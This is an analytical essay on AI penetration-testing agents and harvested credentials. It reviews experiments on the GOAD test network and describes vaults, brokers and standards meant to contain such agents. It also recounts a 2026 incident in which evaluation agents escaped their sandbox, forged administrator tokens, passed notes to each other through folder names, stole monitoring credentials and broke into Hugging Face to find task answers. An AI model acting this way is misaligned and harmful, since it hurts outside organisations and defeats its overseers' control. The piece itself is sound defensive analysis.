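Experiments can test how much of a reachable set an agent finds. Two of the three described here used the Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public training network that the security company Orange Cyberdefense maintains. It has five Windows servers in three domains of Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service, with weaknesses planted throughout.

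Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested their agent on GOAD in January 2025. The agent ran on a Linux machine inside the network and had a list of likely user names but no issued credential for the domains. OpenAI's o1 model planned the attack, and the cheaper GPT-4o chose and ran the commands. They made six two-hour runs, stopping when two in a row produced nothing new. They counted an account as compromised only if the agent obtained its password or successfully used its ticket or hash.

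Each of the six runs compromised at least one account. The average was 1.8 per run, and the runs compromised five different accounts in total. A run cost $23.16 on average. Happe and Cito report a cost of $17.47 per compromised account, which is the average of the six per-run figures. Dividing total spending by all 11 compromises gives about $12.60, and dividing it by the five different accounts gives about $27.80. All of these figures are small compared with the cost of a day of a human tester's time.

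The agent tried guessed passwords, cracked encrypted responses from the domain controllers and searched shared folders. Whenever it analysed one script in a shared folder, it recognized the password inside, which ordinary vulnerability scanners don't do. It failed to decrypt a password in another script and missed a hint in a message between two users. More than a third of its commands were invalid, though it often corrected them after reading the error message. It never used a stolen hash or ticket directly to log in. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent could collect its first credentials in early 2025, but weaker evidence that it could move between machines.

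Happe and Cito (2026) later published a companion report, also called *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, so that others could repeat the work. It covers five model set-ups, including DeepSeek-V3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3, with six runs for each. Happe and Cito supply the logs and analysis software, and advise rebuilding the network after every run because the agent's actions damage it. The report makes it easier for others to check the results, but doesn't independently confirm them.

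*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) studies movement between machines more directly. The paper first appeared in January 2025, but the results here come from a later revision that tests Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released that May. In Incalmo, the model plans in broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carries them out. Another component tracks which machines the agent could attack next, similar to a running estimate of the reachable set that also accounts for software flaws.

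Singer and colleagues built 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines and gave Incalmo five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each. Incalmo had to steal important data or gain full control of important machines. It reached at least one such target in 37 of the 40 networks, while the best earlier system, also using Sonnet 4, did so in three. Successful attacks cost at most about $15 and took 12 to 54 minutes, though one chart shows up to 70 minutes for taking every target. One author works at Anthropic, but the model seems to have mattered less than the surrounding software. With each of ten models, Incalmo succeeded in six to nine of ten selected networks. Without the broad tasks, it succeeded in none of them with any model.

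The count of 37 is generous because it includes any network where Incalmo took at least one target in at least one of five attempts. Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks and took every target in only nine. The model sometimes stopped after its first target, although the component that tracked possible attacks could have shown it more. In the three networks where it failed, it apparently didn't understand that a scan from inside a network can find machines that a scan from outside can't. These agents often stopped well short of their reachable sets.

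Singer and colleagues' examples involve the SSH protocol and flaws in the web software Apache Struts and the Linux tool sudo, so their results provide little evidence about Windows domains. One example is a clear case of credential harvesting. Its network is modeled on the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, with 48 databases behind two web servers. Incalmo could get no further from the first web server. On the second, it found SSH credentials in plain text, used them to enter the databases, and copied the data from all 48 within 54 minutes.

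### Measurements since 2025

The models in the 2025 experiments are now several generations old. AISI has since tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, October 2026) tests nine models on GOAD with NeuroSploit, dos Santos's own harness. NeuroSploit has 22 sets of instructions for particular attacks on Windows domains and seven for longer attack chains. Unlike Happe and Cito's agent, dos Santos's agent started with an issued credential, an ordinary domain account.

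Dos Santos reports that every model took control of all three domains. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was fastest at 118 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slowest at 182. The cost ranged from $71.50 to $124.80. With the harness, the models demonstrated 96 to 100 percent of 14 planted categories of weakness. Without it, three Claude models demonstrated 21 to 54 percent, and the newest did best. Claude Opus 4.8 needed more than 400 minutes without the harness and 134 with it.

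In one example, the agent requested a service ticket, cracked the service account's password from it in 4.2 seconds, and used the account's excessive permissions to take control of the first domain. This took 12.4 minutes in total, so even the shortest session AWS issues would still have been valid when the agent no longer needed it.

The agent also found two passwords in Windows' store of saved logins, three in a browser, and a saved remote-desktop login for a machine outside the agreed scope, the equivalent of partner server F. The harness flagged that login and didn't use it. Without the harness, models scanned or attacked machines outside the scope in 19 recorded instances. A reachable set therefore has to include systems the agent must not enter, and the operator needs something other than the model's judgement to keep the agent out of them.

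These figures deserve caution. Dos Santos tested his own tool, and his paper gives the number of runs per model without the harness as three in one place and nine in another. It also reports cracking the password of the service account sql_svc, though Happe and Cito name that account as an example of one with a strong password that their agent wasted time on. Different versions of GOAD might explain the discrepancy. I find it plausible that, as the paper broadly finds, a 2026 model with detailed instructions can take over a small, weak Windows network in two or three hours, but I would not rely on small differences between models.

 

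None of the three studies counts how often success depended on harvested credentials, though each gives a partial answer. In all 11 of Happe and Cito's compromises, the agent used credentials it had not been issued. This was inevitable, because it started with none and success meant getting one. It may have guessed some of them rather than found them. In Singer and colleagues' Equifax network, the theft of every database depended on SSH credentials from one web server, but many of the other networks also contained exploitable software flaws. All five attacks that Dos Santos describes in detail used a credential beyond the issued account, but he chose them as illustrations, so they don't give a rate.

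### What a weak test network can't show

GOAD's designers planted routes to control of its domains, so an agent's success there shows that it can find and follow such a route, but not how many hospitals have one. The password in dos Santos's example was cracked using a public list of leaked passwords and some standard variations. If the service account had used a long random password, that route would not have existed, and the agent would have needed another.

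The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the agent. Singer and colleagues left them out, and dos Santos acknowledges that coverage would almost certainly be lower on a network with a security team watching. GOAD simulates some user activity, but it can't simulate an administrator who notices a strange login and changes the password. The experiments therefore measure the reachable set when no one responds to the intrusion.

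Because GOAD is public, models may have seen solutions to it in training. Happe and Cito looked for signs of this, such as the agent using a known password without first finding it, and saw none. They only checked models from 2024, and newer models could have seen more published solutions. He and colleagues list CTFusion, a 2026 study of hacking puzzles that detected 71 cases of memorization and a 29 percent drop in success after removing them. They also conclude that puzzle-style tests tend to overestimate real ability and that agents still struggle with multi-stage attacks.

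GOAD consists only of Windows servers, so neither experiment on it tested cloud metadata services or cluster secrets. An agent may do better or worse in a hospital that keeps its records in the cloud.

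## What harvested credentials did in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents harvested credentials from a cloud metadata service and from cluster secrets on systems whose owner had not agreed to a test. GOAD has neither of these credential sources. OpenAI was measuring two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environment through flaws in a package server and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find solutions to the tasks.

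Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were involved. Its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27. The timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. In August, OpenAI published a technical report that dates many of the events to the minute. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, as Fortune (2026) reports, so agreement between the two accounts isn't fully independent confirmation.

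### The login that OpenAI issued

OpenAI issued its agents a login to Artifactory, the package server, so that they could install software without contacting the internet directly. Many runs shared the same login. In May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents did this with the login as issued and without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI's list of events calls these "reader" credentials, although they also let the agents write to the server.

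On June 26, agents used the login to gain administrator rights. Artifactory's token service, which exchanges an old token for a new one, accepted a forged token and returned a valid one with those rights. Within 22 minutes the agents had created two administrator accounts. These accounts did not depend on the shared login, so cancelling it would not have removed them.

Narrower credentials would have helped with only part of this. A login that truly couldn't write would have prevented the message board in its first form. But the agents escalated through a flaw in how the server handled tokens, and they needed only an ordinary login to reach it. A read-only login or a separate login for each run would not necessarily have prevented the escalation, and neither would a one-hour lifetime, since the agents finished in less than an hour.

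A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Responders found an unauthorized account on July 5, after heavy agent traffic made the server unavailable. That day and the next, OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. It removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flawed part of the token service and restricted the requests agents could make.

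These changes closed that route from an ordinary login to administrator rights. On July 9, agents got the rebuilt server to issue anonymous access tokens valid for a year, but they failed to turn those tokens into administrator rights.

Despite the changes, the agents reached an outside website early on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. That afternoon they restarted the message board by writing messages in folder names. The agents still needed the server for software packages, and it still handled some requests from callers with no login, which removing a login could not prevent. Other flaws let agents make the server fetch outside pages. On July 13 the agents regained administrator rights through another flaw.

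### What the agents harvested

The agents found their first harvested credentials in public places. One used an exposed Hugging Face user token on May 13, and others used six on May 26. On July 9, agents searching a public archive of pasted text found a login for the storage service of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They were uploading files with it 45 minutes later. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed writing, and posted them on the message board.

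The previous section calculates the reachable set for one agent, but here any agent could use what another had posted to the message board. Hugging Face credentials from a production server were on the board 26 minutes after an agent first obtained them. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less heavily involved of the two models, took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. An estimate of what a group of agents can reach should therefore pool their credentials at every round.

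The user tokens let agents upload datasets to Hugging Face but did not give them access to its production systems. The agents got in through two flaws in the software that processed those datasets. One made a worker (a server program that processes datasets) return the contents of its own files and settings, and the other made it run the agents' commands. After that, nearly every step relied on credentials that the systems were built to accept or on permissions already in place, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026).

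The table combines OpenAI's report with accounts from two companies that sell access products. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline at length, and Tailscale (2026) describes how the agents joined the private network that runs on its software.

| Harvested credential | Kind | Lifetime | What it opened | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 user tokens in a public dataset | Bearer tokens | Unknown, but valid when found | Write access to users' accounts | No known date; Hugging Face advised users on July 16 to replace their tokens |
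| Cloud keys in a worker's settings | Access keys | Unknown | A cloud storage area | Replacement after the intrusion |
| Database password in the same settings | Password | No expiry | An internal operational database | Replacement after the intrusion |
| Node credentials from the metadata service | Temporary cloud credentials | Hours, but renewable from the machine | The identity of one machine in a cluster | The cluster refused wider listings and secrets |
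| Tokens for a storage component | Kubernetes service account tokens | 24 hours | Enough rights to create pods across a cluster | Revocation after the intrusion |
| Connector secret | Shared machine credential | Unknown | A list of about 54 clusters, and administrator rights on at least two | Replacement after the intrusion |
| VPN key | Reusable enrolment key | Long-lived | The internal network, for 181 devices | Revocation after the intrusion |
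| Source-code key | Private key | Unknown | Hugging Face's private code repositories | Replacement after the intrusion |
| Hugging Face's signing key | Signing key | Until replaced | New valid tokens for internal storage | Hugging Face replaced the key |
| Artifactory's signing key | Signing key | Until replaced | Administrator rights on OpenAI's package server | OpenAI cut the research environment off from the server on July 20 |

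For most of these, "after the intrusion" is based on Hugging Face's general statement that it revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Only the node credentials were limited by a technical control while the agents were using them.

Delinea argues that the agents "never had to defeat an authentication control", which seems broadly right for Hugging Face's systems. It also says that ten of the twelve steps in the chain were credential reads and the other two produced new tokens. But it labels only four steps as reads. The other eight include uploading the malicious file, running code and using credentials to get into other systems.

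### Node credentials and the way round their limits

Each machine in a Kubernetes cluster, called a node, has its own identity. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got the temporary credentials of the node its worker ran on from the cloud metadata service. OpenAI says the cluster accepted them and let the agent read information about that node and the worker's pod. When the agent requested secrets and broader listings, the cluster refused because its rules limit what a node's identity can access.

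Agents running OpenAI's internal research model got much further from similar starting points. A node has to be able to request tokens for the pods that run on it, which is how the supervising program described earlier gives each pod its token. The direct request for secrets failed, but according to Delinea, an agent that had taken on a node's identity used this ability to get tokens for a storage component with more rights, which Hugging Face had allowed to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents also gained full administrator rights on a node and read the secrets from there.

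Neither company explains why one agent stopped at the refusal and another did not. The two clusters might have had different settings, or the first agent might not have looked for a way around it. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a credential is harmless. A hospital checking its own cluster would need to find out which tokens the node's identity can request and what each one gives access to.

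Short lifetimes made little difference here. The agents installed a small control program on the workers, and it sent back each node's current temporary credentials when it started. Agents ran code on 41 workers, so they could easily replace expired credentials. The tokens for the storage component lasted 24 hours rather than the default one hour, and the agents may have chosen that lifetime themselves when they requested the tokens.

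Changing the database password every hour might not have kept the agents out. A worker first returned its settings to the agents at 04:38 on July 11, according to OpenAI, and Delinea puts the database login at 19:59 that evening. A password stolen that morning would have expired by then, but the agents were already running commands on workers and could have read the new one as soon as a worker received it. Hugging Face found no sign that they changed the database or copied it in bulk.

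### One secret with 136 keys

That same evening the agents read a production secret that held 136 keys. In a passage quoted by Delinea, Hugging Face wrote of it, "Everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it." Tailscale and trackr.live give the same number, but they draw on the same timeline, so they don't independently confirm it. OpenAI gives no total, but it says that the next day agents took database credentials, tokens for the company's messaging platform, a cloud account key, a private key for the code repositories and dozens of keys for outside services from three secrets.

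Delinea treats the 136 keys as 136 compromised credentials, which may be too many. Kubernetes uses the word "key" for each named entry in a secret, whether the entry holds a password or an ordinary setting. The intrusion depended mostly on a handful of the keys.

One harvested credential was for an internal connector, a service through which staff and programs reach the company's clusters. Hugging Face gave every cluster the same connector credential and bound it to Kubernetes' built-in administrator group. Delinea quotes the company's description: "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere." A single request to the connector returned the addresses of the clusters behind it, and the agent had administrator rights on two of them within one second. OpenAI's figure of about 54 is the number of clusters on that list, not the number the agent entered.

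Giving the connector a separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights it needed there, would have considerably reduced what the agents could reach, but only if Hugging Face had also stored the credentials separately. If all 54 had been in the secret with the 136 keys, the agents would have read them all at once, though the narrower rights would still have limited the damage.

The VPN key, which let automated test machines join Hugging Face's internal network, mattered because it worked from anywhere. Tailscale says the agents copied it to several outside machines and enrolled 181 devices over several days. Each device received the access of a test machine. A single-use key would have enrolled only one device, and Tailscale says Hugging Face could have avoided storing a key by having its cloud platform verify the test machines' identity. Tailscale found no flaw in its software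 but says it should have been able to prevent the misuse and hadn't made the safer setup obvious enough. It also recommends one of its own products as a remedy for the theft of the 136 keys, so that part of its analysis deserves some skepticism.

Hugging Face had placed network restrictions around its code repositories, which should have made a stolen code credential useless from outside, but the VPN key let the agents connect from inside. They downloaded four private repositories, and on July 13 they changed one and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change. This triggered the repository's automated tests, which ran the agents' code and connected to the network. The pull request was closed without being merged, and no change reached production.

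According to trackr.live, the code token could read and write to repositories and open pull requests. A read-only token would have prevented the code change but not the theft of the source code. The token's network restriction depended on controlling who could join the network, and a reusable key in the same collection of secrets undermined that control.

### Signing keys

The agents could use Hugging Face's signing key to make tokens that the company's services accepted as genuine. OpenAI records that a forged token worked against an internal storage service on the morning of July 12. Expiry dates don't limit someone who can make new tokens, so Hugging Face had to replace the key, which it did.

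OpenAI's own package server shows more clearly how long a stolen signing key stays dangerous. On July 13, agents used a flaw to run code inside Artifactory, read its signing key and forged an administrator token. They left the key material and token-forging software in server storage that anyone in the environment could read. On July 19, agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found the key material, decrypted the key and made a new administrator token. OpenAI notes that these agents therefore did not need to keep a foothold on the server. Their model was not one of the two behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

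OpenAI had not replaced the key in those six days. In the investigation that followed the July 19 alert, it worked out that an earlier run had extracted the key.

The events of July 19, which did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion, show that agents can use harvested credentials faster than responders can stop them. An alert about unusual activity by the package server's cloud roles arrived at 12:03. By 14:43, agents had taken tokens from a machine's files and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud-based secrets service, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the security team's monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

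The secrets service released the 956 secrets because the agents had an identity it recognized. On July 20, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Deleting the accounts alone would not have ended the access while the stolen signing key still worked. OpenAI also blocked the research environment's access to the server that day and later removed the server from the environment.

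### When Hugging Face cancelled the credentials

According to Delinea, Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs of the attack while it was under way but failed to escalate them to a person. The worst of the intrusion fell on a weekend. The last action the company recovered was at 14:14 on July 13, almost 58 hours after a worker first returned its settings to the agents. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face said it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials, begun replacing others as a precaution, and changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

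OpenAI could not have cancelled any of these credentials itself, and it didn't know its agents held them. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with Organization 1, and called Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The two companies realized from this overlap that they might be investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI's package server and the same storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's records, which strengthened the link.

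If OpenAI had been running an agreed test, it could have given Hugging Face, the target owner, an hourly list of harvested credentials. Instead, Hugging Face had to reconstruct the list from its own logs and whatever it could recover from the agents' outside machines. Ordering such a list so that a signing key comes before the tokens it can make is a separate problem. The two credentials show that a target owner can cancel harvested credentials without the operator's help, but they don't show how many of the others Hugging Face had already found by then.

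### Where the accounts differ

The companies' descriptions of the forged tokens are hard to reconcile. According to Delinea, which relies on Hugging Face's timeline, investigators saw the agents use forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI says an agent used one to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, another set of security tasks. Hugging Face acknowledges that the agents reached five customer datasets connected with such tasks, so the disagreement is mainly over which credential they used. OpenAI's version is probably the better guide on this point because it is more specific about the file and OpenAI had the agents' side of the record.

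OpenAI's and Delinea's accounts also differ over the clusters. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one connected cluster and the creation of a highly privileged pod in another. According to Delinea, the agents gained administrator rights on two clusters within a second and reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential. OpenAI calls the access through the connector both "administrator-equivalent" and "read-only", which is consistent only if it means that the agent had full rights but used them only to read.

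The accounts also differ on some times. Delinea puts the first command on a Hugging Face worker at 10:10 on July 11, while OpenAI puts the first confirmed one at 16:07. OpenAI calls that the first known instance, so there may have been an earlier one.

OpenAI reports that agents extracted the VPN key at 20:18 on July 11 and that an outside machine joined the network at 22:59 the next day. Delinea puts the first use at 21:23 on July 11, about an hour after the extraction. A key that expired after a day would still have worked at the time Delinea gives, but not at the time OpenAI gives. The two times could both be correct, since the agents used several outside machines and OpenAI's entry refers to only one of them. If so, a one-day expiry would have stopped some of the 181 enrolments but not the first.

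To run its attack, an agent took over a CyberGym application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. OpenAI's own material contains a smaller discrepancy about whether the application required authentication. OpenAI writes that it required none, but its list of events includes agents sharing an API key for it. Willison, a software developer who wrote up OpenAI's account at the Black Hat security conference, describes the application as having a weak API key. Either way, authentication did little to keep the agents out.

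### Weak passwords in Anthropic's tests

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organizations during misconfigured security tests. In a note added just before it published its analysis, Delinea says the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to investigate, and the techniques were "as basic as weak passwords". Delinea doesn't say how many of the three break-ins depended on a password.

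A weak password differs from the 136 keys because an agent may be able to guess it without first reading anything on the target's systems. Removing secrets from scripts and settings would not prevent that, and neither would giving the agent a narrowly scoped credential. The owner has to use long random passwords, require a second factor at login or limit the number of guesses. An operator can reduce the risk by restricting the agent's network connections to the agreed scope, so that it never reaches the login page of an organization outside the test.

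## Vaults and brokers on the operator's side

Besides restricting its agent's network connections, the testing firm can keep secrets on equipment that the agent doesn't control, with a vault to store or create them and a broker to use them. These tools work well for credentials that the firm and the hospital issue, but less well for harvested credentials, because the agent finds those on the hospital's machines.

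### How a vault makes a secret on demand

The simplest vault stores a password and releases it to approved callers, but the password still works after the caller has finished with it. A vault can also create a new secret for each request, for example when the hospital wants the firm's agent to read one table in a database.

1. A database administrator gives the vault an account that can create other accounts, and writes a template for the new ones. The template says that they can read only that table and last 30 minutes.
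2. The firm's software, running where the agent's shell can't reach it, proves its identity to the vault and requests an account.
3. The vault checks that this identity may use the template.
4. The vault logs in to the database and creates an account with a random name and password.
5. The vault returns both, and records who requested the account and when it expires.
6. After 30 minutes, or earlier if somebody cancels the account, the vault deletes it.

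If the password later turns up somewhere it shouldn't, the hospital can look up which run of the agent it came from. But the vault holds an account that can create other accounts, so it needs the same protection as the token-issuing services described earlier.

HashiCorp, which sells a vault called Vault and a broker called Boundary, demonstrates this in *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI*. In its May 2026 example, an agent investigated a failed website. The software created one temporary account for examining the web server and another, seven seconds later, for a database of affected customers. It created a third about 20 minutes after the first, once a person had approved the repair. Each account's name included the person running the agent and the time, which makes the logs easy to follow.

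A thief who intercepts a secret of this kind can still do damage by using it first, so HashiCorp's claim that an intercepted secret is harmless because it expires after use is too strong.

### How a broker keeps the secret from the agent

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare in which a broker runs in a separate container beside each agent. To use an outside service, the agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the agent has made. It then adds the key, forwards the request and passes back the answer. Because the agent never receives a key, it can't leave one in start-up scripts, workspace files or configuration files that every user on the machine can read, where an earlier audit of the same agents had found keys.

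A broker can also handle interactive logins. Boundary checks whether the agent may reach a machine, gets a short-lived secret from the vault, logs in with it and connects the agent to the open session. This is called injecting the secret. The agent can then run commands on the machine without ever holding the secret.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of one such product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code named the connection it wanted and completed a call to the service without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated web addresses received no credential. The developers ran the test in their own account and only read data from outside services. The result is decent evidence that the product kept the secret from the agent, but the test did little to show whether it would stop a harmful request. According to the paper, the remaining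 risk lies in permissions, approvals and configuration.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

A hijacked agent is one whose decisions somebody else controls, usually through text planted where the model will read it. Intrusion agents are more exposed than most because they read files on machines that other intruders may already have entered. Dantuluri and Sundi propose judging designs on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model produces, so rules that only the model enforces fail. Even then, a good design should keep the agent within the authority it received, make stolen credentials useless elsewhere and leave a record of who acted.

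| Design | What the agent holds | What a hijacked agent can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator hands the secret to the agent | The secret | Copy the secret to another machine and use it for anything it permits, until it expires or someone cancels it |
| Broker injects the secret into a session | An open login session | Do anything the account may do on that machine, including reading other secrets there, until the session ends |
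| Broker signs each request | No reusable secret | Have the broker carry out any request that its rules allow, as often as they allow |

Injection and signing both prevent the agent from copying the secret. A broker that injects the secret controls only whether the session opens, while one that signs requests checks every operation, so it can let the agent add findings to a store but not delete them. Signing requires rules for each service, which is manageable for the firm's own findings store but hardly practical for an unfamiliar hospital network.

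Even a signing broker can't determine whether a permitted request is a good idea. A hijacked agent could fill the findings store with false results using only requests that follow the rules. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocked this kind of attack, but it checks only whether a token is genuine, still valid, presented by its rightful holder and within its limits. It can therefore block misuse that goes beyond those limits, but not misuse within them.

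He and Yu restrict the agent further by requiring a separate approval for each operation. A signed approval names the operation, the target and the exact settings, and contains a single-use number. Before acting, the broker checks that the signature is valid, the approval has not expired, nobody has withdrawn it or changed the policy behind it, and the request matches the approval. The broker also compares the target's current state with its state at approval, so it refuses to open an approved firewall port if someone has since shut down the network behind the firewall.

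If the broker can't reach the service that lists withdrawn approvals, it refuses the request. If it crashes when it may already have contacted the target, it treats the approval as used, and the agent has to apply again. This makes an accidental second attempt unlikely but interrupts some work.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a version that keeps the signing key in hardware, so an intruder who takes over the computer can't copy it. The design borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a key held on a phone or computer. Each service gets its own key, and trusted software, rather than the agent, determines which service a request is for, so a fake login page can't trick the agent into signing a request for the real one. A person can also approve individual actions from another device. The paper presents the design as a starting point for a standard.

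Zhou and Zhang identify two conditions that designs of this type depend on. The agent must be able to reach the service only through the intermediary, and the intermediary must carry out exactly the operation that the person approved. An operator can arrange both for its own services, but a harvested credential often breaks the first condition.

### Holding harvested credentials for approval

The firm could also use these tools for credentials the agent harvests. Each one would go into the firm's vault, a person or an automated check would compare it with the agreed scope, and the broker would use it only after approval.

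Ridge Security, which sells automated penetration testing, describes a design much like this in *Your Pentest Agent Needs the Credential. Its LLM Doesn’t* (2026). In its example, the customer gives the agent a test login for a web service, and the service unexpectedly returns another user's access token. The harness stores the token and shows the model only a label for it. To try the token on an administrators' page, the model names the label in its request. The harness checks its policy and gives the real token to the tool that contacts the page.

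Replacing the token with a label is more useful than blacking it out, because the agent can plan with the label and use it several steps later. The label also keeps the customer's secrets from the company that runs the model. Ridge Security notes that secrets can also escape through logs, caches, error reports and the final written report, so the harness has to cover those too. It lists a dozen tests for parts of the problem, such as detecting secrets, but says that none covers the whole sequence from finding a secret to using it with approval. The post gives no test results for Ridge's own design.

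Detection is probably the weakest step. The harness has to recognize a secret before the text reaches the model, and penetration tests produce many strings that only look like secrets. Patterns can find keys with a standard format but may miss a password in an ordinary sentence or script. Happe and Cito noted this weakness in ordinary scanners, and a filter that shares it would pass the password to the model. Ridge Security suggests adding a model that runs locally. No filter can hide a password that the model guessed, since the model wrote it.

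### What the check has to know

The first step in the check is to identify whose credential it is. Kubernetes tokens name their holder, and a hash in Windows memory normally comes with an account name, but a password in a script may come with no name. The hospital can usually identify its own accounts, so a list of the accounts it puts in scope would settle many cases in advance. Cobalt, a penetration-testing company, says it agrees on login identities, targets and approval points before an autonomous test begins.

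Finding out what the credential opens is harder. Often the only sure way is to try it, and each attempt is a login that may be outside the agreed scope. People also reuse passwords, so one password may open several accounts. An approval should therefore name both the credential and the system where the agent may use it. In the six-system example, the hospital could approve the cloud key for account D and refuse the VPN key, which opens a partner laboratory's server.

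Finally, the firm should check whether the credential's owner consented, because the hospital can't consent for everyone whose credentials are on its computers. A nurse may have saved a personal email password in a ward computer's browser, or a script may contain a key to a supplier's system. The hospital's contract covers neither, so the firm should report such credentials without trying them. OpenAI's agents found and used a storage login belonging to Organization 1, which had not consented.

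Forty credentials and 20 machines give 800 possible logins, and a person who spends a minute reviewing each needs more than 13 hours. A fixed rule can handle most of them by approving listed accounts on listed machines and refusing anything clearly out of scope, which leaves the unclear cases for a person.

### Why a shell inside the target defeats the rule

Suppose the agent has a general shell on ward computer A and finds the administrator's hash there. A also has the programs for logging in to other machines, and file server B accepts logins from A because staff need them. The agent can log in to B without going through the firm's vault or broker, because neither is on the path between A and B.

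The harness can replace any secrets that appear in the output of the agent's commands. But the agent can write a script that reads a password and uses it at once, without the password appearing in the output. The agent may not even need to read the credential, because Windows lets programs that run under a logged-in user's account open shared folders with that user's tickets. This is use in place, meaning use of a credential from the machine it belongs to, rather than copying it and using it from another machine.

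HashiCorp says that the agent never sees any credentials, but Boundary can only guarantee that for the ones it injects. In HashiCorp's demonstration, the agent used administrator rights to read the failed website's settings file during its investigation. The file held only a port number and a message, but such files often hold database passwords. If this one had, the agent could have read the password and might have connected to the database directly from the web server.

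He and Yu avoid this problem by assuming that the agent holds no other useful credential. Their design also requires the target systems to accept changes only from the broker, apart from emergency accounts for people. A hospital could do something similar during a one-week test by making a few important servers accept administrator logins only through the broker. Its own administrators and programs such as backups would then have to use the broker too. Doing this for every machine would disrupt the hospital far more than the test is worth.

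Alternatively, the firm can withhold the shell and use a system like Singer and colleagues' Incalmo, in which the model only chooses broad tasks and other software carries them out. That software could request approval before each move. Incalmo did well in its tests, so an agent restricted this way can still be useful. However, it can only use techniques that somebody has already programmed, and customers often hire testers to find techniques nobody has thought of.

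### What the rule still achieves

If the agent has a general shell, the rule can't stop it from using the credentials it finds, but the hospital still gets a record of those it hands over. The hospital can then start cancelling them during the test, before the final report. The record will omit any credentials the agent used without reporting them, and it has to be stored where the agent can't change it. OpenAI's agents took credentials for the security team's own monitoring tool on July 19, so tampering is a realistic risk.

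When the agent follows the rule, the wait for approval also gives the hospital time to cancel the credential or warn the administrator whose account it is.

Finally, it makes a breach of contract easy to identify. The contract can say that any login with a harvested credential is a breach unless it was approved. The hospital can then compare its own login records with the firm's list of approvals, without having to work out what the model intended. If the administrator's account logged in to B from a ward computer without approval, and the administrator didn't do it, either the agent broke the rule or someone else is in the network. HashiCorp says that Boundary administrators can also end a live session and replay SSH sessions afterwards, but a login from A to B wouldn't pass through Boundary.

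### What testing standards require

OWASP, the community body for software security, has a standard for automated testing platforms, *APTS*, that covers credentials found during a test. Astra, a security company, dates the first version to April 2026 and calls *APTS* the first formal governance standard for autonomous penetration testing. *APTS* describes itself as a complement to older testing methods such as the Penetration Testing Execution Standard. It applies to both in-house and commercial platforms and is still at version 0.1.0.

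OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) has 173 requirements in three cumulative tiers, with 72 in the first. The first tier makes "Discovered Credential Protection" mandatory and requires platforms to check scope before each action and to enforce a list of permitted actions outside the model. The requirements on managing credentials throughout their life and on controlling lateral movement appear only in the second tier. A platform could therefore meet the first tier without meeting the specific requirement on lateral movement, which is how an agent uses most harvested credentials. A hospital that hires an autonomous tester should probably ask for the second tier.

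In May 2026 the project added a template for recording where a credential came from, what it opens, who can use it, and when it was replaced, cancelled or destroyed. Hinotoi-agent (2026), who contributed the template, explains in *docs* that it adds no new duty because the second-tier requirement already covers credentials that testers use, encounter or generate. A completed template would contain nearly everything the hospital needs to cancel harvested credentials after a test.

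OWASP doesn't certify platforms, and it accepts a company's assessment of its own product without an outside audit. The standard therefore binds a testing firm only if the hospital puts it in the contract, which is fairly easy because the requirements are numbered.

According to AWS's *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing*, customers of its commercial testing service can type in a login directly, which AWS considers best for development and testing, or use AWS's credential management, which it recommends for production. Customers can also list web addresses that the agent must not test. The login settings apply to credentials issued to the agent, while the address list could also restrict its use of harvested ones if the service checks every connection against the list.

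### Who can do what in the three settings

| Control | Contracted tester | Laboratory | Covert state operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the credentials it issues | Yes, together with the target owner | Yes | Only for its own servers and services |
| Hold harvested credentials in a vault | Only those the agent hands over | Only those the agent hands over | Only those the agent hands over |
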